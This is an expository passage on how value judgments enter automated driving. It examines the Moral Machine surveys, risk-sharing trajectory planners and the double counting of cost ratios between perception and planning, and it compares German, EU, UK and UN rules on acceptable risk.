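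The largest attempt to collect opinions about automated cars is the Moral Machine, a website that asks people which of two groups should die in a crash. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and gender, and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's.

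Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to the answers, and none of them reversed a preference. Differences between countries were larger; for example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The participants had chosen to visit the website, so they didn't represent their countries' populations.

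In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the website had forced people to treat lives unequally. They asked about 2,350 people in the US and UK similar questions. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. Another group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% of them chose that option.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggested that the third option could have been worded just as accurately as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that far fewer people would then have chosen it. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points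 on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

The reply also presented new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set a slider for each factor after answering their dilemmas. The middle meant equal treatment. Users most often chose it for gender, fitness and social status, but they still favoured the young. The sliders' starting positions were based on each user's earlier answers, which may have influenced the result, although nearly all users moved at least one slider.

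The two sides therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. When asked directly, few people want cars to take gender or status into account. The two sides do disagree about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality and the slider users did not. If a survey leaves out an option, a cost matrix based on it can contain a preference that people would reject if they saw it written down.

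The disagreement about age matters less in ordinary driving. In the dilemmas, saving a child meant killing someone else. On a street, a car can treat hitting any person as equally bad and still slow down more for a child than for an adult, because children are more likely to run into the road.

### From what people think to what a car should do

Even a perfect survey would only show what people think. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone, including facts about people's moral opinions. In the Moral Machine data, for example, people in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving characters of high social status. If opinion determined what is right, cars in those countries should do more to protect high-status people than cars elsewhere.

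Adding the premise that machines ought to share people's values would make the argument valid. But Kim and colleagues point out that this premise would itself need justification, which further facts about people's opinions can't provide. They also don't recommend training machines on the judgments of professional ethicists, since research has found that ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

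They propose instead that ethical principles, which philosophers defend by argument, determine what has to be true for an action to be acceptable. Observation, including observation of people's values, then determines whether it is true. For example, a principle might allow a car to expose pedestrians to a risk only if they would accept that risk in return for the benefits of automated driving. A survey could help establish whether they would accept it, but the principle itself would still need a moral argument.

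This is a sensible way to use the Wuppertal data, but philosophers disagree about the principles too. Someone who wants to minimise total harm might reject the principle in the example and accept a risk that pedestrians object to if it saves enough lives overall. A regulator would have to choose between the two views, so the question of who decides would remain.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more fundamental objection to putting values on one scale. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good, a relation she calls parity. Suppose someone finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea. If the two were equally good, a slightly better cup of tea would be better than the coffee. But often the person still can't say that either is better.

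The same test works for error costs. Suppose someone can't say whether one missed pedestrian is worse than 1,000 needless stops. If the two were equally bad, adding ten more stops would make the stops worse, but the person may be just as undecided at 1,010. A cost matrix can't represent this indecision because it requires an exact number of stops that is as bad as one missed pedestrian. The participants in the cancer study, who knew which mistake was worse but not how many times worse, may have been in this position.

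They may also have been unsure of their own values. A defender of the cost matrix can say that an exact ratio exists and people need more time or better information to find it. Chang replies that someone tasting coffee and tea already has all the relevant information. That is persuasive for drinks, but much less certain when the question is about thousands of braking decisions and nobody has had to consider it before.

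Even if Chang is right, the car must still brake or not brake, so it needs a threshold. Perhaps every ratio below 100 makes the car clearly too careless and every ratio above 100,000 makes it useless, while those in between are on a par. A cost matrix with a ratio of 5,000 would then be acceptable, but so would one with 500, and neither would measure what people value. Chang's view undermines the claim that a survey can discover the correct matrix, but engineers could still use one that somebody has chosen for good reasons.

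If the arguments leave a wide range of acceptable ratios, it also matters more who chooses one, because an engineer's knowledge gives them no special right to choose for everybody else.

### Consent and legitimacy

The best defence of public participation is that people who have to live with a risk are entitled to a say in it, whether or not their views are right. Similarly, few people believe that 50 km/h is the morally correct speed for a town, but they can accept that limit because a body they can vote out set and published it, and can change it.

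Awad and colleagues (2018) give a more practical version of this defence. They write that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, the ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected the result and refused to use the cars. They don't think public opinion should necessarily decide the policy, and they hope their experiment will lead governments to hold inclusive public consultations. But public acceptance of a rule is different from its legitimacy. People may happily use a car whose rule nobody has told them about, and a properly elected authority may adopt a rule that many buyers dislike.

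Individual consent isn't enough either, since pedestrians could refuse only by staying off the street, and 520 volunteers in an online survey can't consent on behalf of a city. For people outside the car, the nearest substitute is a public decision that includes them, is informed by the expected numbers of injuries and needless stops, and allows the rule to be revised once the actual numbers are known.

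A survey can show the authority where passengers and pedestrians disagree, but the authority would still have to choose a threshold and justify it to the people it puts at a disadvantage.

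## Values in the choice of the car's path

Even with a public threshold for when a car has to treat an object as a person, the planner would still determine how much room the car gives that person, or how long it waits behind a cyclist before overtaking. It usually does this by assigning a penalty to every possible path and choosing the one with the lowest total. These penalties contain value judgments of their own, which can repeat or contradict those in the perception software.

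### What a planner adds up

In a simple version, the cost of a path is

cost = w · (p₁ · H₁ + p₂ · H₂ + …) + lost time

Here p₁ is the probability that the path leads to a collision that hurts the first person, and H₁ is how badly it would hurt them, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible. Each product, such as p₁H₁, is one person's risk, and the sum includes the passengers. The weight w is the number of seconds of delay that are as bad as one person being certain to suffer the worst possible injury.

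Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist now or wait 20 seconds for a wider stretch of road. The summed risk is 3 in 10 million for overtaking and 1 in 10 million for waiting. The planner rates the two paths equally if w is 20 / 0.0000002, or 100 million seconds. The car overtakes if w is smaller and waits if it is larger. Setting w to 100 million seconds means treating a death as equally bad as a little over three years of delay, a judgment few engineers would write down.

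The plain sum gives everyone's risk equal weight. A manufacturer could multiply the passengers' terms by 2, and the car would then impose up to two units of extra risk on people outside it to remove one unit of risk from a passenger.

Real planners often measure lost progress less directly. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that penalises the squared difference between the car's speed and a reference speed. If the reference is 10 metres per second, each second at 8 metres per second adds a penalty of 4, and each second standing still adds 100. Driving at 8 for 24 seconds therefore has a lower total penalty (96) than standing still for one second (100), although it loses 48 metres of progress rather than 10. Squaring is mathematically convenient, but here it also penalises stopping heavily, even when a pedestrian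 at the kerb may need the car to stop.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary driving requires weighing people against each other. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, treat each person's safety as a claim on the car and argue that in normal conditions the car can satisfy all the claims at once. It would need rules for ranking the claims only in an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre. By contrast, Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, holds that even the distance a car keeps from others affects how fairly it distributes risk.

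Almost every trip ends without harm to anyone, as Evans and colleagues rightly say. But if a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times at an extra risk of 2 in 10 million each time, the expected harm is equivalent to 20 worst-case injuries. The weight determines whether those injuries happen, even though no single manoeuvre looks like a dilemma.

### A planner with principles for sharing risk

A sum of risks takes no account of who bears them. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore combined it with other principles in a planner they developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). A journal published the work in 2023. The planner repeats four steps:

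1. It generates many possible paths and estimates each detected road user's risk on each path.
2. It separates the valid paths from those that are physically impossible, lead to a collision or exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It computes a cost for the valid paths from risk, comfort and progress. If there are none, it takes the best remaining group and considers only risk.
4. It chooses the path with the lowest cost.

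To estimate harm, the team fitted a formula to US crash data. It uses the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle hit. There are separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. Mass matters a great deal because when a 1.5-tonne car collides with a 15-tonne truck, the car's speed changes ten times as much as the truck's. The formula does not include age or gender.

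Four principles then determine the risk part of the cost:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk of all road users. (This is yet another use of the name "Bayes".)
- The equality principle minimises the differences between their risks.
- The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of someone who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, but never ignores it completely.

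The last principle is meant to deter pedestrians who would step in front of cars because they know the cars will brake. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one running for their life, and that the software can't tell them apart.

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo published the main criticism of the planner in 2023. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues report a further complaint that it is unclear how the designers selected the principles and how the planner resolves conflicts between them.

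Such conflicts are easy to find. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, even built an online survey around them. Participants judged imaginary situations as outsiders, without knowing which of the people they might be. One question offered these options:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average risk | Difference in risk | Worst possible harm |
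|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | Unharmed | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The average risk is the same, so the Bayes principle has no preference. Equality favours B and maximin favours A.

Geisslinger also ran a planner with each principle alone in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and added up the harm from all the collisions. Subtracting the harm to unprotected people from the total for everyone outside the car gives a separate figure for people in other vehicles:

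| What the planner minimises | Harm in the automated car | Harm to unprotected people | Harm in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Differences in risk | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Weighted mixture of all three | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Only the car's own risk | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
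| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The equality principle was the safest for unprotected people but raised the total by more than a third compared with minimising average risk. This is a familiar problem with equality, since two risks can be equalised by increasing the smaller one. The maximin principle did badly for everyone, probably because it ignores probability and so accepts likely injuries to avoid a worse but very unlikely one.

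Compared with the selfish planner, the mixture reduced the harm to unprotected people by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as shifting risk from them to the automated car. By the figures above, though, harm rose by 0.51 in the car and by 1.07 in other vehicles, so the people in other vehicles bore about two thirds of the increase.

These totals come from a fairly small number of crashes, in scenarios that were often deliberately difficult and in which other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. They are good evidence that the principles conflict, but not a reliable estimate of how many injuries each would cause on real streets. Because the other paths were fixed, only the automated car could avoid a collision, so Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle.

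Values also affected the maximum acceptable risk. Adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the mixture lowered the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter limit of 1 in a million raised it to 12.73, probably because a car that slows down gets hit from behind if nobody else ever brakes. When every path exceeds the limit, the car must still take one of them. Geisslinger and co-authors had pointed out in earlier work that a planner, unlike a trolley, has no initial setting that it follows if nobody intervenes.

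TUM (2023) had tested the planner only in simulation, but announced that it would test it on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR.

### What the survey weights leave open

The weights in the mixture came from the survey's 247 participants, who were mostly men and mostly from Germany. On average they gave 53.5% to the Bayes principle, 34.7% to maximin and 11.7% to equality. For 80.6% of participants, some mixture of the three explained all nine of their answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. So the principles seem to describe the way many people think about risk. But participants disagreed widely about the mixture, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus that everyone would accept.

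The percentages may also mean something different on the road, because the survey used large probabilities so that people could understand them. If all the probabilities in the question above were a thousand times smaller, the two options would differ by 0.0004 in equality instead of 0.4, but still by 0.4 in worst possible harm. With unchanged weights, maximin would outweigh everything else. Geisslinger and colleagues anticipated this and raised the harm to a power, which shrinks the maximin term. A power of 10, for example, turns a harm of 0.6 into 0.006 but leaves a harm of 1.0 unchanged. Somebody also has to choose the power. In the simulation, the mixture behaved much like the Bayes principle alone, which suggests that maximin had far less influence than its 34.7% implies.

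The survey had no questions about progress either, so the public had a say in how the car divides risk between people but not in how much risk it takes to arrive sooner. Geisslinger set the weight of risk against speed and lane position by experiment, using an ordinary planner, and kept it fixed. In the overtaking example, this weight determines whether the car waits 20 seconds to reduce the risk to the cyclist.

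### Risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. They argue that the same encounter can be riskier for one party than for the other, because a collision would hurt one of them more or because one knows less about what the other will do. The first part of the criticism seems unfair, since the Munich harm formula assigns a cyclist and a car different levels of harm from the same collision. The second part does add something, because an automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may know exactly where both vehicles will be when the other driver doesn't.

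Their planner therefore makes two estimates for every possible collision. The first uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second uses that road user's presumed uncertainty about the car. The planner can minimise the first estimate ("egoistic"), the second ("altruistic") or their average ("collective"), in each case together with the penalty for lost progress.

The team tested it in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merging situations and 65 taken from recordings of a US highway. Since no good model exists of what other drivers expect a car to do, they set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They ran each scenario seven times, with only one run for the egoistic planner because this setting doesn't affect it.

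Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk, because it exposed the car to much more risk without consistently reducing the risk to others much further.

In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass first. But the collective car didn't always wait. In a merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap if the others' uncertainty about it was low, and dropped back to a larger gap if that uncertainty was moderate or high. Averaged over each group of scenarios, the distance the car covered changed by less than 2%, so passengers would hardly notice the difference.

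The other vehicles in these simulations didn't react to the car, which weakens the result considerably. A driver's surprise is dangerous mainly because of what the driver does next, such as braking too hard or swerving, but here surprise could raise the estimated risk without ever causing a crash. The planner was minimising the same estimates that the percentages describe, so it isn't surprising that others' risk fell once the planner took it into account. The small size of the trade-off is more informative.

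If other drivers reacted to the automated car, the benefit could be larger, because fewer people would be startled into a mistake. It could also be smaller if drivers learned that automated cars give way and began to cut in front of them. The scenarios also provide little information about pedestrians, for whom the difference in harm is greatest.

Accepting slightly more risk for the sake of others fits what Krügel and Uhl found when they asked people to position a car between two other road users. But the researchers chose to weight the two sides equally. Someone who thinks passengers should bear most of the risk, because they chose to travel by car, would want a different weighting.

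### Scoring each stakeholder's reasons

A planner can also keep its own costs while a second program checks the result. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), this second program, the supervisor, scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each stakeholder. The supervisor is based on meaningful human control, the idea that an automated system must respond to the reasons of the people concerned.

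The example is again a car behind a slow cyclist on a road where it may not use the opposite lane:

- The policymaker's score stays at 1 as long as the car keeps to its lane, and falls as it moves further across the centre line.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car is closer than 8 metres, and falls further once that has lasted 5 seconds.
- The driver's score falls once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

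If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor triggers a search for a new path, and the planner may then apply a lower penalty to the forbidden lane. In the simulation, the ordinary planner stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds.

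Beyond its limit, the driver's score is multiplied by exp(−0.2), about 0.82, for each further second of waiting, and the policymaker's score is multiplied by the same factor for each further metre in the oncoming lane. One more second of waiting therefore counts as much as one more metre over the line, a trade-off that is easy to miss in the formulas. The policymaker's score falls to 0.7 only when the car is about 1.8 metres over the line, half the width of a typical lane. The researchers based the distances and waiting times on studies of cyclists and drivers, but the 0.2 is an adjustable setting, and a traffic authority might well object to it.

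The supervisor can only report that someone's reasons are no longer satisfied, not determine whose should prevail, and overtaking temporarily lowers the policymaker's and the cyclist's scores. In the companion paper on assessing alignment, the same team addressed this by giving each stakeholder a weight and adding up the weighted scores for four possible paths, with no oncoming traffic. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight for the cyclist favoured the widest gap, and more weight for the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could change which path scored highest.

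Oddly, equal consideration for all three leads to the closest pass. Many cyclists would probably conclude that the formula doesn't represent them well, and the team names translating reasons into formulas as a limitation.

The team multiplies the total by a balance factor to prevent anyone from being ignored. The factor is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when someone has no weight. But for any given weights, it is the same for all four paths, so it can't change which path wins, except that at 0 all four tie. It therefore works more as a warning about lopsided weights than as protection for the neglected person.

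The scores are most useful as a record. After a complaint, an investigator could see from them, but not from a single total, that the car crossed the line because of the driver's impatience and not to give the cyclist more room.

### Counting the same value twice

All these planners depend on perception software that may already contain a cost matrix. If the planner and the perception software both favour the same people, the car counts one value twice.

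Suppose survey respondents judge missing a pedestrian to be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, so the car should brake when the probability of a human exceeds 1%. The perception team builds this ratio into training, and as a result the network outputs 9% for objects that are human only 0.1% of the time. The planning team uses the same survey to set the braking threshold at 1%. The car then brakes for these objects, even though they are human less often than the threshold requires.

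The two ratios multiply, even though neither team has made a mistake by its own standards. Training with the weight makes the predicted odds of "human" 99 times as high, and the planner then brakes at odds of 1 to 99. The car therefore behaves as if a missed pedestrian were 99 × 99 = 9,801 times as bad as a needless stop, and brakes when the true probability of a human is above about 0.01%.

A similar problem arises if perception applies the costs correctly but passes on only a label. Take the earlier example with three actions. If a person is there, keeping going at full speed has a cost of 1,000 and slowing down has a cost of 100. If no one is there, slowing down has a cost of 1 and braking hard has a cost of 10. When the probability of a human is 2%, the expected costs are 20 for keeping going, 2.98 for slowing down and 9.8 for braking hard, so the car should slow down. But a perception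 system with a threshold of 0.1% outputs the label "human", and a planner that treats the label as certain brakes hard.

The Munich planner could have this problem. As Geisslinger acknowledges, its risk model covers uncertainty about where road users will go but not about what the software has detected. If the software is biased towards classifying objects as human, the planner assigns each false pedestrian the full estimated harm of an unprotected person, and it may move the car closer to a real cyclist to protect someone who isn't there. If the software mistakes a real pedestrian for road, none of the planner's principles for sharing risk can protect that pedestrian.

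One could defend double counting as a safety margin, and engineers would notice a car that brakes constantly and probably reduce the planner's weight until the test drives went well. The car might then behave sensibly, but neither the network's probability nor the planner's weight would mean what it appears to mean, and a later change could be dangerous. For example, if the planning team had reduced its ratio from 99:1 to 1:1 to compensate for the weighted network, and the perception team then switched to an unweighted network with better probabilities, the threshold for braking would jump from 1% to 50%.

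Alternatively, perception could pass all its probabilities to the planner, which would apply the cost-based rule once, to paths instead of classes. For the object with a 49% probability of being human, the planner would compute each path's cost if the object is a person and its cost if the object is road, then weight the two costs by 49% and 51%. The costs could then depend on the situation, for example on the distance to a truck behind the car.

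However, this design needs more computing time, because the planner has to forecast an object's movements separately for each thing it might be. In Geisslinger's unoptimised prototype, assessing risk increased the computing time per path by 145%, even with only one class per object. The low probabilities also have to be accurate, which is hard to check.

Because the network gives every patch of road some probability of being a person, the perception system must discard the least likely candidates to keep the list manageable. That cutoff is another threshold, but it does little harm if it is far below any probability at which the planner would act. The maximin principle would fit badly into this design, because a planner using it would react as strongly to a 0.01% chance of a pedestrian as to a certain one.

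If there is enough computing power, it is better to apply values only once, when the car chooses its path using probabilities from perception. The car then weighs one kind of mistake against another in the ratio someone chose, apart from errors in the probabilities. If perception has to send labels instead, the perception and planning teams should at least choose their ratios together and test the whole car.

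### When one network turns images into a path

A network that maps camera images directly to a path may never output class probabilities that engineers could combine with a cost matrix. The path still depends on value judgments, which enter through training. A network trained to copy human drivers learns to keep the same distance from cyclists as those drivers do, whether or not the cyclists find it acceptable. If training penalises the squared distance between the network's path and the driver's, a path half a metre closer to the cyclist than the driver's gets the same penalty as one half a metre further away. This applies the equal-cost rule to positions instead of classes.

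Suryana and colleagues suggest that their weighted scores could also evaluate the paths of such networks. The network would have to propose several paths, and another program would have to locate the cyclist, because the formulas use the distance between the car and the cyclist. They also propose inferring from the chosen path the weights that would explain it. A regulator could use this to estimate which values a car's choices reflect without seeing its code, but would need many varied situations because one choice is compatible with many weights.

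Human ratings bring in people's judgments more directly. Waymo's 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving, WOD-E2E, contains about 12 hours of recordings selected for rare and difficult situations. Raters scored possible paths for the car from 0 to 10. A network does well on the dataset's test if its path is close to one that the raters scored highly, even if the human driver drove differently.

Developers can also train on such ratings. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained their model, Poutine, on recorded driving and then refined it with fewer than 500 rated scenes. Poutine won Waymo's 2025 competition for networks of this kind.

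Rating paths avoids one of the main problems of the Wuppertal survey, whose participants had to guess what a car would do after mistaking a person for road. Someone who rates a path can see what the car does. But a single score combines safety, progress and everything else the rater cares about. If one path gets 8 and another gets 5, nobody can tell from those scores how much delay the rater would accept to avoid a given risk.

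The ratings also reveal little about very small risks. A path past a parked van with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a hidden child looks just like one with a 1 in a million chance, and a rater would probably give both the same score. But a cautious cost ratio differs from a careless one in how it treats these two risks.

These scores reflect the values of the people a company asks, and the company's instructions influence their answers. Pedestrians who live on the streets where the cars drive may judge the same paths differently. A company could ask passengers and pedestrians to rate the paths separately, which would at least show where they disagree. Training the network on the average of the two sets of scores would hide this disagreement.

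## What law, ethics commissions and safety standards already settle

A company can't adopt every value its raters express, because public rules exclude some. As of late 2026, these rules rank several kinds of harm, forbid a few distinctions between people and limit total harm. They rarely specify how much worse one outcome is than another, so manufacturers still decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

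### The German Ethics Commission

The German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which published 20 rules. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, whose 14 members included an auxiliary bishop, the chairman of a federation of consumer organisations and Volkswagen's head of research and development. Chan and colleagues point out that neither this commission nor the European and international ones they looked at explicitly mention the problem of decision rules. Several of the German rules nevertheless restrict the cost matrix.

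Rule 2 permits the licensing of automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". This limits the total harm but does not set the cost of each kind of error. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance. An automated car might injure 40 with a threshold of 10% for "human" and 25 with a threshold of 1%. With 0.1%, it might injure 30, because it would brake too readily and other vehicles would run into it from behind more often. All three thresholds satisfy the rule, although they imply cost ratios of 9, 99 and 999.

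Rule 5 requires cars to drive defensively and pose "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". Driving on at full speed in the 51/49 scene is hard to reconcile with that, so the rule at least settles that failing to detect a pedestrian is worse than stopping unnecessarily, though not how much worse. Taken literally, the rule would keep cars parked, since that poses the least risk. The commission wants cars to prevent accidents "wherever this is practically possible", and someone has to decide how much delay is still practical.

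Rule 7 puts people before property and animals when a car can no longer avoid a dangerous situation. The commission also ranks highly developed animals above ordinary property, without specifying how much more each category counts than the next. This ranking is enough when the harms are certain. But if people always come first, the car must swerve into an empty parked car even when there is only a 0.01% probability that the object ahead is human. To apply the rule to probabilities, engineers need either a finite ratio for how much more people count than property or animals, or a minimum probability below which the car ignores the possibility of a person.

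The commission had doubts about rule 7 because damage to property can hurt people later, for example if a tanker spills oil or a city loses power. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

### Reducing injuries without trading victims

According to rule 8, nobody can program a decision between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 forbids distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but states that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

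The last two parts of rule 9 seem to contradict each other, since a braking threshold that protects pedestrians can expose the people in the car behind to more risk. The commission answers that nobody knows before a trip who will get hurt, so a program that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest at that point, including anyone it later harms. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. In the two-stage distinction by Chan and colleagues, the commission tolerates such programming at stage 1 but forbids sacrificing particular people at stage 2.

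It attaches a condition, which is that the program must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose human drivers would injure 50 pedestrians and 50 people in cars, and compare three settings for an automated car:

| Setting | Pedestrians injured | People in cars injured | Reduction for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 80% and 80% |
| B | 5 | 8 | 90% and 84% |
| C | 1 | 20 | 98% and 60% |

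Read literally, the condition allows only A, even though B is safer for both groups. The commission is very unlikely to have wanted that result. If the condition means only that everyone's risk has to fall, all three settings meet it, and the choice between B and C still depends on how one weighs the risks to the two groups.

The literal reading would also conflict with an opinion that seems widespread. When Krügel and Uhl's German participants moved the automated car away from the neighbouring vehicle with more people in it, they raised the risk for a few people to lower it for many. A lawyer could cite the report to classify this either as general programming to reduce injuries or as a forbidden offsetting of victims.

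The commission did not reach full consensus on what a car should do if several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them. It thought that minimizing deaths would appear reasonable, but asked for further study.

### Groups instead of totals

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on automated driving. The first is that manufacturers should ensure that the cars don't increase physical harm to their users or other road users, compared with the harm conventional driving inflicts "on these groups" (quoted in Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics of automated vehicles*).

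Comparing groups is stricter than comparing totals. If human drivers would injure 60 pedestrians and 40 passengers, and automated cars would injure 70 pedestrians and 10 passengers, the total falls from 100 to 80. This is a positive balance of risks, but automated cars fail the European test because pedestrians are worse off.

The expert group also asked for wider public deliberation, more attention to vulnerable road users and more choice for the people who use the cars. The German commission relied more on prohibitions. The expert group's first recommendation limits how far users' choices may endanger pedestrians, but the limit is already very loose. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians could rise thirteenfold before pedestrians were worse off than with human drivers, and the limit loosens further as the cars improve.

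### The law in late 2026

Four sets of rules show how lawmakers define acceptable risk:

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | In force | Human life has the highest priority; no weighting by personal characteristics |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Overall risk no higher than with manual driving |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in 2024 | Safety principles must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers |
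| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | No unreasonable risk; at least the level of a competent and careful human driver |

In Germany, driverless cars may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament. The newest rules are the UN's, which the responsible UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

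These standards compare automated cars with different human drivers. The EU compares the car with "a manually driven vehicle", including those with drunk or distracted drivers. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over some distance, but would cause only 60 if they were all careful. An automated car that causes 80 over the same distance would pass the EU test and fail the UN and British ones. The difference is smaller in practice, because the EU also tells manufacturers to take account of data on competent and careful drivers when they set their safety targets.

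*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is the most detailed of these texts. It suggests a limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. To show with 95% confidence that it stays within this limit, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. That would take 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than eight years. The 271.3 million miles in Waymo's analysis amount to only about 14 million hours, if the cars averaged 20 mph. The limit is therefore useful as a design target, but it is almost no help in comparing two braking thresholds.

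One clause directly restricts the cost matrix. It requires that the protection of people outside the car "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of those inside. A planner that counts the passengers' risk double would break this rule, at least in emergencies, where the clause applies. The egoistic matrix of 2019 would also violate its spirit. The clause doesn't forbid giving extra weight to people outside the car.

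The braking assumptions in the test requirements contain another judgment of this kind. When a vehicle cuts in front of a bus with standing passengers, the regulation assumes that the bus brakes at no more than 2.4 metres per second squared, because harder braking could throw people to the floor. When a pedestrian or cyclist gets in the way, the assumed figure is 6. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the bus therefore has to avoid a vehicle only if it cuts in at least 3.05 seconds before the collision, but has to avoid a pedestrian who appears about 1.3 seconds before. Officials have in effect decided that protecting a pedestrian justifies more danger to standing passengers than protecting the people in another vehicle does. This is sensible, but it makes confusing a person with a vehicle a serious error, and using the costs from three of the four groups in the Wuppertal survey made that error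 more likely than using the default rule.

Other tests require the car, at any speed up to 60 km/h, to avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at walking pace. If the pedestrian was hidden, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting them. A car that braked for every shadow could pass both tests. The regulation also calls for cars to avoid disrupting traffic, but its performance requirements set no maximum for needless stops. It regulates missed pedestrians much more closely than false alarms, so it leaves largely open how heavily a decision rule should weigh a needless stop.

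*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) added rules for cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone or anything in their path. At that speed a needless stop does little harm, so a very low threshold for stopping is easy to accept. But the manufacturer still specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. For driverless cars on ordinary streets, the EU kept its limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

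### What makes a risk unreasonable

The phrase "unreasonable risk" comes from engineering. ISO 26262, the main international standard for failures in vehicle electronics, defines it as a risk that people would judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition therefore ties how safe a car has to be to what society thinks is right. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but fails to detect a pedestrian.

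That seems to support the Wuppertal group, since a survey is one way to find out what society thinks. But a common opinion is not necessarily "valid", because it can conflict with the constitution, as a preference for saving people of high status would. A survey is evidence about the moral concepts in a society, and courts and parliaments help decide which of them count.

The EU's regulation uses a comparison instead of moral concepts. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle". Engineers can measure this, but the definition assumes that people find the present risk of driving reasonable. They may have tolerated it only because they had no alternative.

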